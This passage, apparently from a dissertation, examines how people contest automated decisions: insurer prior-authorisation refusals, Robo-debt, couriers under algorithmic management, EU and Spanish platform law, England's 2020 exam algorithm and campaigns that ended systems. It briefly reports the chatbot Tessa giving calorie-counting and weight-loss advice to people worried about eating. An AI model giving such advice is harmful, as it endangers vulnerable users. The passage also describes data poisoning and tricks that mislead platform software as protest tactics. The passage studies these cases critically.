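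The table combines three analyses by KFF, a health policy research organisation. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has figures for 2025. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) cover 2024. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within Medicare, the government programme that mainly covers older people. Medicaid covers people on low incomes. People without other insurance can buy a plan on HealthCare.gov.

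| Type of insurance and decision | Year | Refusals | Refusals that people appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, requests for treatment | 2025 | 12% of requests | No figure | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, requests for treatment | 2025 | 14% of requests | No figure | 47% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, requests for treatment | 2025 | 18% of requests | No figure | 43% |
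| Medicare Advantage, requests for treatment | 2024 | 4.1 million, or 7.7% | 11.5% | 81%, at least in part |
| HealthCare.gov plans, bills after treatment | 2024 | 85 million, or 19% | 0.3% | About a third |

The two Medicare Advantage rows do not show a trend, because the 2025 figures cover non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, while the 2024 figures cover all requests and count partial successes.

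Objecting often works for those who try it. In 2024, people appealed about 470,000 Medicare Advantage refusals and won at least something in about 380,000 cases (81%). Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million. Those refusals would probably have been overturned less often, because the people who appealed probably had stronger cases. But even a 20% success rate would have meant more than 700,000 further successful appeals, nearly twice the actual number. Some appeals may have succeeded because the doctor sent in a missing document, not because the insurer had misjudged the original request.

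An insurer can therefore reverse most of the refusals that people appeal and still save money on those that nobody appeals. In 2024 Centene refused 12.3% of requests, one of the highest rates among large Medicare Advantage insurers, and reversed 95.5% of the refusals that patients or doctors appealed. These figures are consistent with Centene refusing requests in the hope that patients would give up, but they do not prove it.

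Many patients do not know they can appeal to someone other than their insurer. In a 2023 survey, only 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. KFF found that when HealthCare.gov insurers rejected an appeal over a bill, people took the case to an outside reviewer only about 4% of the time.

Automatic review may make appeals more effective. If a Medicare Advantage plan rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which does not happen in the other two programmes. According to KFF, the health department's inspector general has suggested that this review leads plans to look more carefully at first appeals, which might explain why a higher share of them succeed. The patients and treatments also differ between the programmes, so the comparison is only suggestive. It does fit the model,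 because a plan that expects an independent review has less to gain by ignoring the first objection.

### Did a person or a program refuse?

None of these figures separates refusals by software from refusals by people. Medicare Advantage plans do not have to report how many requests they refuse using technology such as AI, though a bill before Congress would require it. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* cites evidence that human reviewers and older kinds of algorithm also make many wrong decisions, so the successful appeals should not all be blamed on AI. In New York, the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 38% in 2019 to almost 53% in 2025. Healthcare Dive, reporting on a study in the medical journal JAMA, lists human error and outdated clinical criteria among the possible causes.

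A pilot scheme called WISeR comes closer to a test of AI. Since January 2026, patients in traditional Medicare in six states have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, and private technology companies review the requests with tools that can include AI. Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the companies' pay depends on requests that do not end in a paid claim. As safeguards, a clinician must review every refusal, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

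The second safeguard is like the court that orders repayment but adds no penalty. Suppose a company earns $100 for each refusal and refuses 1,000 requests. If patients appeal 100 of these and win 80, the company loses $8,000, which is only 8% of its income from refusals, even though patients win four out of five appeals.

Pressure from the agency that runs Medicare may matter more. Between January and March it wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of refusals. The public learned of the letters in October, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had sued for records. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says an earlier batch of about 1,000 pages shows widespread delays, refusals and reports of harm to patients. Cohen writes for EFF, but the agency's letters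 raise some of the same concerns. The records do not show how many of the refusals were wrong or whether AI caused them.

### What people need in order to contest

Unlike most decision subjects, patients often have a doctor who appeals for them. The doctor's office knows how to appeal, has the medical records and wants the insurer to pay. A rejected job applicant has nobody like this to help.

In one study in *Understanding Decision Subjects’ Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) interviewed people about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. The interviews suggested that people's ability to contest a decision depends on their dealings with others, including officials who can help them make sense of it and third parties who support them. Lawyers and designers, by contrast, often picture contestation as one person exercising a right against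 one organisation.

Help of this kind lowers c, the cost of objecting. In the earlier example, someone with a one in four chance of winning should object if c is 0.2 but not if it is 0.3. An adviser who fills in the form with her could therefore lead her to object, even if her case is no stronger.

Yurrita Semperena also ran an experiment on how fair people thought an automated decision process was. Explanations and a way to appeal both made the process seem fairer. Human oversight had no clear effect, though in a later study people did think that human involvement made decisions fairer. These experiments measured how fair a process seemed, and did not measure how much an explanation helps someone write a successful appeal. A deployer could make a process seem fairer by adding an appeal form that hardly anyone uses and that rarely changes a decision.

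The dissertation's dedication mentions people "who made a conscious decision not to speak up". Counts of complaints and appeals leave them out, and in the model they may have been right to keep quiet.

### Robo-debt

Australia's Robo-debt scheme was a large-scale test of individual objection. From July 2015 to November 2019, it claimed debts from welfare recipients based on their averaged income. Recipients could ask the agency to review a debt and then appeal to a tribunal that could set it aside.

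Some people who objected won. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, decided in five cases that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal any of these decisions and kept using the method. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. An appeal would probably have led to a public ruling. When Carney's term ended later that year, the government did not renew it.

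The game helps to explain this, with one change. The average debt was about A$4,000, and the government claimed A$1.76 billion in total. Giving way to one person cost it very little, but losing a case that applied to everyone would have cost a great deal. It therefore had good reason to give way to anyone who might win in public. In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged a debt of about A$4,000 in the Federal Court with the help of legal aid lawyers. The agency recalculated her debt as zero before a judge could rule on the method.

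The lawyers then brought a second case for Deanna Amato. The agency had claimed A$2,754 from her and had already taken her tax refund. This time the case reached a result on 27 November 2019, when the government conceded and the court declared that the demand for the debt was not valid. About a week earlier, the government had announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone.

The government was slow to repay and compensate people. In May 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million on 470,000 debts. In June 2021 a judge approved a class action settlement that added A$112 million in compensation. The judge also found that the government had unlawfully claimed debts from about 433,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

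Other kinds of pressure had achieved less. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and recommended clearer letters and better service, and ministers cited his report to defend the scheme. A royal commission found in 2023 that officials had misled him, and that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging of this kind was probably unlawful. These officials could learn little from complaints because they already had the most important information. Newspapers reported on wrongful debts from early 2017, but voters re-elected the government in May 2019.

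Tribunal appeals helped the people who made them, but the scheme kept running for more than two and a half years after Carney's first decision. The ruling on Amato's debt of A$2,754 helped bring about refunds on hundreds of thousands of other debts, mostly for people who had never gone to a tribunal.

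## How do workers managed by algorithms respond?

Platform work is a good place to test Hirschman's categories, and researchers have applied them to platform workers more directly than to any other group subject to automated decisions. Software governs almost everything about a food courier's work, but she can log off whenever she likes and often has a rival's app on the same phone, whereas Australians who received Robo-debt demands could not choose another benefits agency.

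### How an app manages work

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign and price work, and to rate and discipline workers. On a delivery platform, the software offers a courier an order at a fee it has calculated, tracks her journey and compares her speed with its estimate. The customer may then rate her, and the platform can use her ratings and times to decide which orders or shifts she gets next. The platform may close her account (known as deactivation) if her record is poor or the software flags her for possible fraud.

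A courier could object at each stage, but usually only in the ways the app allows.

| Decision | What the courier can do | What may prevent it from working |
|---|---|---|
| Which order she gets | Decline it | She earns nothing while she waits for another |
| What she earns | Query a deduction through the app's chat | She may get only an automatic reply |
| How she is rated | Explain a delay to the customer, or report a slow restaurant | The rating may stand anyway |
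| Whether she keeps her account | Appeal | She cannot work on that app in the meantime |

Platforms can also change how they calculate pay, as Deliveroo did in Bologna (Frapporti and Pirone, 2023, *Exit, voice, and loyalty in the platform economy of Bologna city*). In 2019 some riders still earned €7.50 an hour before tax, plus €1 per delivery. From late 2020 Deliveroo paid by the delivery, with a minimum of €10 per hour of delivery time, which the platform estimated. If a rider logged in for four hours and the platform counted two and a half as delivery time, her guaranteed minimum was €25, or €6.25 per hour online.

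### What happens when a courier objects

For *Tensions in algorithmic HRM* (2026), Duggan, Dasgupta and colleagues interviewed 32 food couriers, 22 in Ireland and the rest in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. Couriers could often send a complaint but rarely reached anyone who could change a decision. One man's app froze during a delivery, and the platform cut his pay for being late. When he complained through the chat, he got an automatic message. Another courier waited more than 20 minutes for a restaurant to finish an order. He explained the delay to the customer, but the customer complained that the food was cold, and the courier's rating fell immediately.

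On a delivery app there may be no manager to approach, and couriers can rarely dispute what customers report about them. Duggan and colleagues call the result "enforced silence". Earlier research on silence at work mostly studied employees' reasons for choosing not to speak, such as fear of a manager. Some of the couriers had given up complaining, including one who had complained all the time at first.

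The interviews are good evidence of where objections fail, but weaker evidence of why. Duggan and colleagues suggest that platforms restrict voice deliberately, partly to avoid the cost of handling grievances. That is plausible, but they interviewed only couriers, not the people who design or run the apps. They also chose couriers who had been delivering for at least three months, so they missed anyone who quit in the first few weeks after a bad experience.

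A survey of 260 food couriers and ride-hailing drivers in China appears to contradict them (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Voice in the algorithmic era*). Workers who perceived more algorithmic control reported speaking up more, with a correlation of 0.46. Perceived fairness statistically accounted for almost all of this association. Workers who perceived more control tended to think the platform was fairer, and those who thought it was fairer said they spoke up more.

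Much of the contradiction comes from what the survey measured. Its three questions about voice concerned constructive suggestions, such as ideas for new policies. A driver's proposal for a better pick-up point would count, but a courier's dispute over a deduction might not. The questions about control covered whether algorithms tracked workers' location, ranked them and "intelligently" assigned their work. A worker who agreed that algorithms assigned work "intelligently" could have meant it as praise.

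The fairness questions are a bigger problem. One was whether workers had been able to express their views about the platform's procedures, which is nearly a question about voice, so some of the link between fairness and voice comes from overlap between the questions. Each worker also answered everything at once, so the survey cannot show what caused what. Workers may, for example, have come to think the platform fairer because it had adopted their suggestions.

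The Chinese couriers may also have had someone to talk to. Liang and colleagues interviewed 22 other workers, and some couriers among them said they could report problems to a station manager. But they expected little from doing so, and most of the interviews resemble the Irish ones. One worker called feedback "just a facade", and Liang and colleagues describe a "collective silence" among people who depend on the platforms and think complaining is pointless.

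The survey suggests that workers make more suggestions when they think a platform treats them fairly, especially if they also feel it values their advice. The survey does not show that tighter control gives workers more influence.

### Working for two apps

In Hirschman's account, customers either buy from a firm or stop buying. A driver can move some of her hours from Uber to Lyft and move them back later. Carlson, Yeaton and Meier call this partial exit in *(Partial) Exit and Voice in the Labor Market*. If 1,000 Uber drivers who work 40 hours a week each move ten of those hours to Lyft, Uber loses a quarter of their working time but keeps all 1,000 drivers.

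Carlson and colleagues asked whether drivers use voice less when partial exit becomes easier, as Hirschman's book mostly suggests. They collected 681,669 posts that 15,489 drivers in 59 American metropolitan areas wrote on a large online forum between January 2014 and January 2018. They compared the posts with Lyft's share of ride-hailing sales in each area the month before, allowing for lasting differences between areas and for changes that affected all areas at once.

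Exit and voice rose together. As Lyft gained ground on Uber, drivers wrote more in the forum's section on Lyft, including about working hours and signing up, and more in the section on advocacy, where they discussed strikes and whether they should count as employees. Posting did not rise significantly in any of the ten other main sections. The effect was modest. A 30% increase in Lyft's share was associated with about one extra advocacy post a month for every nine drivers.

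Carlson and colleagues attribute this to fear of punishment. Uber could deactivate a driver without giving a reason, and some drivers believed it had done this to critics. Suppose a driver earns $800 a week from Uber and thinks joining a campaign carries a 10% risk of losing her account. If she has no other work, her expected loss is $80 a week. If she could earn $600 from Lyft instead, it is $20. Consistent with this, drivers mentioned being "fired" or "deactivated" less often where Lyft had grown.

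Airline passengers can complain without this risk. Carlson and colleagues cite a study which found that airlines with less market dominance were less likely to receive angry tweets when their service got worse, presumably because passengers switched instead. On this account, better alternatives reduce voice when complaining is safe and increase it when complaining is dangerous. In the theory of credible exit, alternatives help people because the organisation fears losing them. Alternatives also helped these drivers by giving them less to fear from the organisation. A driver who has moved only half her hours away from Uber also still has a reason to want it to improve.

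Posts on a drivers' forum are limited evidence, because drivers who write about a strike may not join it, and those who post are probably more committed to the work than most. The study also did not observe how many hours drivers moved to Lyft, or whether Uber changed anything in response. Working for several apps is not always a sign of discontent. Many riders in Bologna did it to get more orders or better fares, and 14 of the 32 couriers whom Duggan and colleagues interviewed also used more than one app. Frapporti and Pirone add that food delivery platforms in Bologna paid almost the same, so switching between them offered riders little escape.

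### Why cleaners left and couriers protested

Frapporti and Pirone used Hirschman's categories to compare different kinds of platform worker. They drew on a project that interviewed 229 people in seven European cities. The 29 interviewed in Bologna were 15 Airbnb hosts, 12 Deliveroo riders and two cleaners who found work through the platform Helpling. Frapporti and Pirone concluded that in Bologna the cleaners mostly chose exit, the riders voice and the hosts loyalty.

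They explain these differences largely by the type of work. A cleaner may return to the same home every week, so she and the customer can agree to stop using the app and avoid its commission. A courier meets a new customer with each order, so has no such opportunity. But couriers see one another in the street, and in Bologna they formed a union, Riders Union, which demanded a minimum wage, guaranteed hours and social protection. The hosts, who generally earned enough from Airbnb and saw themselves as entrepreneurs, formed a local association that cooperated with the company.

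The comparison is useful, but two cleaners are too few to show what cleaners generally do, and Helpling hardly existed in Bologna. In Berlin, where it was much bigger, private arrangements of this kind were less important and some cleaners had begun to organise. The hosts are also a doubtful example of loyalty, because they were fairly satisfied, whereas Hirschman's loyal members stay even though the organisation has got worse.

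Workers elsewhere have also created ways to speak up where platforms offered none. *A Systematic Review on Worker Voice in the Platform Economy* (Dasgupta, McDonnell and colleagues, 2024) examined 91 articles and found that workers used voice to help one another, organise, attract public attention and confront platforms. Many workers began with a group chat or a conversation at a pick-up point, and some of the groups they formed grew into unions or cooperatives. Couriers and drivers found this easier than online freelancers, who may live in different countries and never meet.

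Mutual help fits Hirschman's definition of voice only loosely, because couriers who warn each other about a slow restaurant are not asking the platform to change anything, though they may later use the same chat to plan a protest. The review also cannot show how common these responses are. Dasgupta and colleagues selected articles about voice, and only four of the 91 were purely quantitative, so workers who say nothing hardly appear.

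### Tricking the algorithm

In Poland, where unions had almost no presence on platforms, workers rarely protested even when conditions got much worse. For *Coping with precarity during COVID‐19* (2021), Muszyński, Pulignano and colleagues interviewed 17 food couriers, nine translators and four IT freelancers between March and December 2020. Demand for food delivery rose sharply at the start of the first lockdown, and platforms recruited thousands of people who had lost other jobs. Once demand settled, the platforms had too many couriers and cut their rates. Most of the 30 interviewees stayed and adapted. A smaller group stayed but also used some form of voice, and four left or were trying to.

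Much of what Muszyński and colleagues count as voice was done in secret. After failing to interest his colleagues in a union, a courier named Kuba found that he could sometimes log in as a car driver while riding a bicycle or scooter, which reduced the platform's fee and brought him more profitable orders. Another courier, Rafał, worked with friends to make the Glovo app treat them as newcomers, who got better orders, without losing their ratings. A courier in the study by Duggan and colleagues waited until he was well on his way to the customer before telling the app that he had left the restaurant, which made him look very fast.

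Muszyński and colleagues compare such tricks to what the political scientist James Scott called "weapons of the weak", the quiet resistance of people who cannot safely rebel. The comparison is a good one, but the tricks do not seem to be voice in Hirschman's sense. Kuba earned more, but the platform's managers did not learn that he thought the fees were unfair. Tricks can even mislead managers. If many couriers report leaving the restaurant later than they did, the platform will record very short journeys, and managers may conclude that its time limits are generous.

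The tricks are not a form of neglect either, because they take skill and attention. Frapporti and Pirone argue that platform workers cannot neglect their work, since a passive worker stops getting orders. That is probably true of effort, but some of the couriers Duggan and colleagues interviewed had stopped caring about the job while still doing what the app required, and the platform would have had no reason to notice.

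Two of the Polish workers did get what they wanted by asking. Matylda, a translator, persuaded clients to warn her when they would have less work and to pay for research she had been doing for free. Artur, a courier, befriended the dispatchers who allocated shifts, and they gave him priority. Both could speak to a person with the power to agree. But Artur's arrangement didn't help other couriers, and may have left them with worse shifts.

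### Who can afford to leave

If a delivery platform cuts its rates by 20%, a courier who earns €1,700 a month from an office job and €300 from deliveries loses €60 a month, or 3% of her income. A courier who earns €1,500 a month, all of it from the app, loses €300, or 20%. The second courier has far more reason to object or leave, but she would lose all her income if she left without another job or if the platform closed her account.

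Money from elsewhere makes leaving a platform less risky, but it also makes a bad platform easier to tolerate. Three of the four Polish workers who left or tried to leave were couriers with fairly low earnings, while savings, family help or other work enabled many others to stay. Barbara, a successful translator, lost almost all her clients when the lockdown began. She lived on her savings, lowered her rates and took nearly every job she was offered until her income recovered.

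The workers who left needed a steadier income than the platform could give them. Michał began delivering for Glovo after he lost his previous job. When the company removed its guaranteed rate, he complained to the platform, the dispatchers and the firm that held his contract, without success. He then found a permanent job in manufacturing. He was thinking of delivering again, but only as a side job, because he would no longer depend on it.

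Four such cases, from a year when few firms were hiring, do not establish who usually leaves. Nine of the 17 Polish couriers had lost a job around the time of the lockdown and had found no other work. A Chinese driver told Liang and colleagues that he was too old to find another job easily. Online freelancers have a further reason to stay, because the platform keeps their ratings and portfolio and they would have to start again elsewhere.

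Even workers who can afford to leave may have little influence if they are as easy to replace as couriers were in Poland in 2020.

### The Platform Work Directive

About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, would give them a right to an answer whether or not the platform can easily replace them. It presumes that people are employees if a platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform can prove otherwise. Its main rules on algorithms are as follows:

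- A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account.
- The platform must explain decisions that software takes or supports, and must give written reasons for the most serious ones, such as closing an account or refusing payment.
- A worker can ask for a review of such a decision, and the platform must reply within two weeks.
- Workers and their representatives must receive information about the systems that monitor workers or make decisions about them.
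- The platform must consult employees' representatives before it introduces such systems or changes them substantially.

Most of these rules, but not the right to consultation, also protect self-employed people. The rules go further than Article 22 of the GDPR, because a platform could not avoid giving an explanation by having an employee click "confirm". The courier whose app froze could demand to know why he had lost pay and ask for a review. The man with the cold food might find it harder because the complaint came from a customer, and he could probably challenge only what the platform did with the complaint.

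The directive also requires platforms to let workers contact one another privately, without monitoring what they write. This could matter as much as the right to review, since couriers have so far had to build their own networks in group chats and outside restaurants.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, but only four of the 27 did so in time (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). They were Italy, Slovakia, Estonia and Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About half of the countries that had not acted by 1 December were debating bills. In Germany the process had barely begun. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026, *Employees without Employers*) wrote in November that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states,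 was still asking the government for a draft.

The delay matters because a courier generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until her country passes a law to implement it. Until then she can rely on Article 22, but only if the decision was solely automated.

Bronowicka and Kocher also point out that many German couriers work for subcontractors instead of the platform whose app directs them. The Bundesrat wants platforms to employ couriers directly. Polish couriers often work through intermediaries in a similar way. The directive requires member states to give people who work through intermediaries the same protection, but a courier may still have to work out which company has to give her an answer.

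### Spain's rider law

Spain has had two of these protections since 2021, so its experience gives some idea of how they work. Its rider law presumes that delivery riders are employees if a platform manages them through an algorithm. It also lets elected works councils in any industry find out the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs.

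The right to information did little for many riders at first, because only employees can have a works council. Glovo, one of the largest delivery platforms in Spain, kept treating most of its riders as self-employed despite heavy fines. It waited until December 2024, more than three years after the law took effect, to announce that it would start employing them. Deliveroo left Spain in November 2021, so riders also had one fewer app to work for.

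Just Eat, by contrast, employed riders, and in December 2021 it signed an agreement with Spain's two largest unions that provided for a joint committee on algorithms. In this case, the right to information gave riders' representatives a regular channel to the company. There is little evidence on whether the committee has changed how the software assigns work.

The law does not require a company to change a rule that its works council dislikes. Suppose representatives learn that the software gives the best shifts to riders who accept at least 90% of orders. They can then explain why a rider who turned down dangerous journeys lost her Friday evening shifts and argue for a lower threshold, but the company may keep it at 90%. In Frey and Schneider's terms, the representatives have affective voice, and they need a collective agreement, a court ruling or a strike to make it effective.

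The EU directive would strengthen their position by requiring platforms to consult them before major changes and allowing them to bring in an expert, whom larger platforms must pay for. It would not give them a veto. Spain missed the December deadline, which only four countries met, so its riders were still waiting for the directive's full protection.

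## Can affected groups change or stop a system together?

Couriers can organise partly because they keep meeting outside the same restaurants. Rejected job applicants and benefit claimants rarely meet, so most of them face a decision alone. Yet some people in similar positions have found one another and made an organisation change or withdraw a system.

One advantage of complaining as a group rather than separately is that members can share the cost. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in Idaho, where an algorithm cut the home care budgets of people on Medicaid. Their lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of work to get a settlement. If the lawyers had charged $200 an hour, the case would have cost about $440,000, which no claimant could have paid alone. A group of 2,000 claimants could have covered it by paying about $220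 each.

A group can also see patterns that its members cannot see alone. A patient who loses ten hours of care a week cannot tell whether the program made a mistake in her case or cuts everybody's hours. In Missouri, legal aid organisations and researchers worked with home care nurses, who filled in assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect those patients. Gig workers have begun to share data too. In a seven-day trial of a tool called *Gig2Gether*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that workers hoped to use pooled records to investigate how platforms' algorithms behave.

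Finally, a group can make a threat that would be empty coming from one person. In the earlier example of 100 couriers waiting for 80 orders, the platform loses no orders if one courier logs off, but it loses half of them if 60 log off together. *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024) describes a similar tactic among Uber and Lyft drivers in the United States, who turned off their apps at agreed times so that the software would register a shortage of drivers and raise fares. A group can also threaten an organisation's reputation or the supply of data its software depends on.

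### Responses from below

The drivers' trick is one of 169 responses that DeVrio and colleagues collected from 96 documented cases. They call these responses "from below" because the people responding had no direct power over how an organisation designs or uses its software. They sorted the responses into nine types and identified three purposes: to protect oneself or others from harm, to put pressure on those in charge, and to strengthen one's ability to do either later. The last column of the table adds Hirschman's terms.

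| Response | Example | Purpose | Exit or voice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working around the system | Chinese couriers ignore the app's route and take shortcuts | Protect | Neither |
| Using the law | Business owners file almost 700 reports about Yelp with a federal regulator | Pressure | Voice |
| Investigating | A Rotterdam resident asks for the data behind her welfare fraud score | Strengthen | Neither, but it may lead to voice |
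| Impairing the system | Amazon drivers put stickers over the cameras that monitor them | Protect, pressure | Voice if they mean it as a protest |
| Depriving it of data or use | Facebook users log out for a week | Protect, pressure | Exit, at least for a time |
| Confusing it | People install software that clicks on every advertisement | Protect, pressure | Neither |
| Complaining | YouTube creators appeal when the software stops their advertising income | Protect, pressure | Voice |
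| Publicising the harm | Students protest against their exam grades | Pressure, strengthen | Voice |
| Organising | Chinese couriers set up chat groups | Protect, strengthen | Neither, but it may lead to voice |

Several of the responses are neither exit nor voice. People who work around a system or confuse it are still using it and have not asked anybody to change it. These tactics may help them, but only as far as the system allows. For example, some Booking.com users thought its software made hotels' ratings too high, so they entered lower scores than they otherwise would have. But they could not push a hotel's overall rating below 2.5, the lowest the site could produce.

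Investigating and organising come before voice. Hirschman could leave them out because his railway customer already knew that the train was late and who ran it. A claimant may first have to discover that a program exists, find out what it does and meet other people it has harmed. If she fails at any of these steps, she lacks either a specific complaint or people to join her in making it. Hirschman's scheme also has no category for tricks and workarounds, but leaving out investigating and organising is the larger gap.

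DeVrio and colleagues did not rate how well each response worked. They collected only responses that had left a public trace, so people who gave up do not appear. Their early cases also came disproportionately from richer countries. They note that much of the work of responding falls on people of colour and on sexual and gender minorities, who are already more exposed to the harm. Collective action divides this work among those who take part, but it does not shift any of it to the people who caused the harm.

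### How organisations come to abandon a system

Johnson and colleagues asked what happens before an organisation abandons an algorithm because of the harm it does or might do. They searched research papers and news reports, went through every incident in three databases of AI failures up to the end of 2023, and asked researchers and campaigners for more cases. From the campaigns they found, they chose 40 to study in detail. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems in at least one place and were still using the other 16.

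The campaigns tended to go through six stages, though not always in order. People discovered the system or its harm, gathered evidence, publicised it and argued with the organisation. The organisation then decided whether to repair the system or drop it. The sixth stage covers what happened after the system ended.

Pittsburgh's pilot of predictive policing, in which software suggests where crime is likely, went through these stages over more than three years. It began in February 2017 without public notice. Residents could first learn of it in October 2018, when the university researchers involved published a paper. Students at the same university then requested official records, and in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, they started a petition that gathered 3,600 signatures. The city said the pilot had ended, and in September the council banned predictive policing.

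The National Eating Disorders Association in the United States offered a chatbot called Tessa to people worried about eating and their bodies. In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa gave advice about counting calories and losing weight. A vice-president of the association accused the activist of lying, but the post spread widely, and two days later the association announced that it would shut Tessa down.

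Johnson and colleagues found that organisations dropped consumer products faster than systems that governments or companies used to make decisions about other people. Users of a chatbot know it exists and can show others what it said, but someone the police rank as a risk may not know about the ranking. Most organisations that abandoned a system did so by choice, often after press coverage or a post that spread widely. Abandoning a system took much longer, often years, when a court or regulator had to force the organisation to do it.

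This fits the earlier evidence about who has influence, but visibility may be only part of the explanation, because a chatbot is also easy to switch off. An agency that stops using a program to set everybody's home care budget needs another way to set those budgets the next day. The systems that attracted attention fastest may therefore also have been the easiest to abandon, and 40 cases studied through public documents are not enough to separate the two explanations.

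The way the researchers chose the cases limits the study in other ways. Nobody knows how many campaigns failed without leaving a record, so the 24 abandoned systems do not show that campaigns succeed 60% of the time. The researchers needed enough public information to construct a timeline, so they could hardly include a campaign that the press had ignored, which makes it difficult to judge how much press coverage helps. They also acknowledge that organisations may have had private reasons for dropping a system, such as its cost or pressure from shareholders.

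Even a successful campaign often does little for people the system has already harmed. Johnson and colleagues found that most organisations did not revisit past decisions. As far as they could tell, no employer that stopped using a hiring algorithm reread the CVs it had rejected. In Arkansas, the state paid $460,000 in a settlement to three people whose home care an algorithm had severely cut, with no contribution from the vendor. Hundreds of others in a similar position got nothing.

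Vendors can also sell the same product elsewhere. After Los Angeles stopped using the predictive policing software PredPol, the company changed its name to Geolitica and kept other customers. When a deployer stops using a product, it exits from the vendor, but this can leave the vendor's business largely unchanged.

### England's exam grades in 2020

England withdrew its exam-grading algorithm unusually quickly, and the withdrawal changed past decisions as well as future ones. Because of the pandemic, the government had cancelled exams that summer, including A-levels, which largely determine university places. Teachers sent in the grade they expected each student to get and ranked the students in each subject. The exams regulator, Ofqual, feared that teachers would be too generous, so it used an algorithm to bring the grades into line with earlier years.

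For most classes, the algorithm relied on the teachers' ranking and the school's results over the previous three years, adjusted for how well its students had done in earlier exams. If nobody at a school had got an A in chemistry in those three years, its best chemistry student would probably get a B, even if her teacher was sure she deserved an A. Very small classes mostly kept their teachers' grades, which helped private schools because they have more such classes.

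Students received their results on 13 August, and nearly 40% of the grades were lower than their teachers had proposed. Students protested in the streets, and some prepared to go to court. On 17 August the government and Ofqual gave way and agreed to give students their teachers' grade, or the algorithm's if that was higher. The results affected students in more than 160 countries, DeVrio and colleagues note, so exam boards also revised grades abroad.

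These students had no credible exit, because no other body could give them the grade they needed that summer. In the game, an organisation ignores anyone who cannot leave, so the government should have ignored them. But they had several advantages that benefit claimants usually lack.

The students all received their results on the same morning, so they could compare them immediately, and journalists had thousands of similar stories to choose from. This resembles Schoppa's example of a sudden rise in the price of water. Robo-debt demands, by contrast, arrived one household at a time over several years. The students also had teachers who could say publicly that the grades were wrong, and parents who could vote. They came from families of every income, and nobody suspected them of cheating, whereas the agency in effect suspected people with Robo-debts of doing so.

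The government also had less reason to resist. The teachers' grades were ready to use, whereas an agency that gives up an algorithm for allocating care may have to train new assessors. Universities needed to settle their places within weeks, so delay would have made things worse for the government too. Scotland had already reversed a similar scheme on 11 August. Giving way raised grades above those of other years and gave more students a claim to a university place, but the government did not have to refund hundreds of millions of pounds.

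Families in Amsterdam had almost none of these advantages when they challenged a crime prevention scheme called the Top400. Crooks, D'Ignazio and colleagues report in *People's Practices in the Face of Data Power* that the city used two data models to help select more than 300 children and young adults between 2016 and 2019. One model picked out 125 children who had been in contact with the police but had not been arrested or charged. The city advised its staff not to mention the word "algorithm" if parents asked why their child was on the list.

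Some mothers feared that speaking publicly could bring more stigma or reprisals. A filmmaker who had already spent more than four years on the subject worked with a human rights lawyer and a researcher to go through over 2,000 pages of official documents. Their documentary and report came out in November 2022, but the mayor rejected the families' claims. By then the families had considerable voice and influential allies, but there were few families, and many people would have seen the scheme as a sensible way to prevent crime.

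The two cases differ in too many ways to show which advantage mattered most. They do suggest that people who cannot leave have a better chance of changing or stopping a system when a decision affects many of them at once and when others are willing to take their side. An organisation may deprive people of both advantages, intentionally or not, if it decides about each person separately and does not disclose how.

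### Withholding data

Some groups may be able to put pressure on a company without publicity, because its software depends on their data. Nicholas Vincent and colleagues call this power data leverage, and their paper *Data Leverage* (2020) describes three ways to use it. People can withhold or delete their data (a data strike), deliberately supply misleading data (data poisoning), or give their data to a competitor they prefer (conscious data contribution).

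People can take part in a data strike by leaving a service, using it less, or using it with software that blocks tracking. They aim to make the company's recommendations or predictions worse until it makes concessions. But withholding new data does not change a model that the company has already trained. Suppose a music service trains its recommender every January on the data of 10,000 users, and 3,000 of them stop sharing data in February. The strike has no effect on the model until it is retrained eleven months later. Even then, the company can keep using the strikers' old data unless the law makes it delete them. As Vincent and colleagues point out, a strike's effect therefore depends on whether regulation can make companies retrain or delete their models.

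Withholding data can be exit or voice, depending on what else the strikers do. Someone who deletes her account has left, and the company loses her data as well as her business. Someone who stays but blocks tracking partially exits, like the driver who moves some of her hours from Uber to Lyft. In both cases the company may notice that it has less data without learning why, which is the weakness Hirschman saw in silent exit.

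A strike is both exit and voice when the strikers say what they want. The Facebook users who logged out for a week were protesting against misinformation in advertisements that disproportionately targeted Black users. They left publicly and only temporarily, so that the company would know what it had to change to keep them. If enough people join, this kind of strike works better than exit or voice alone.

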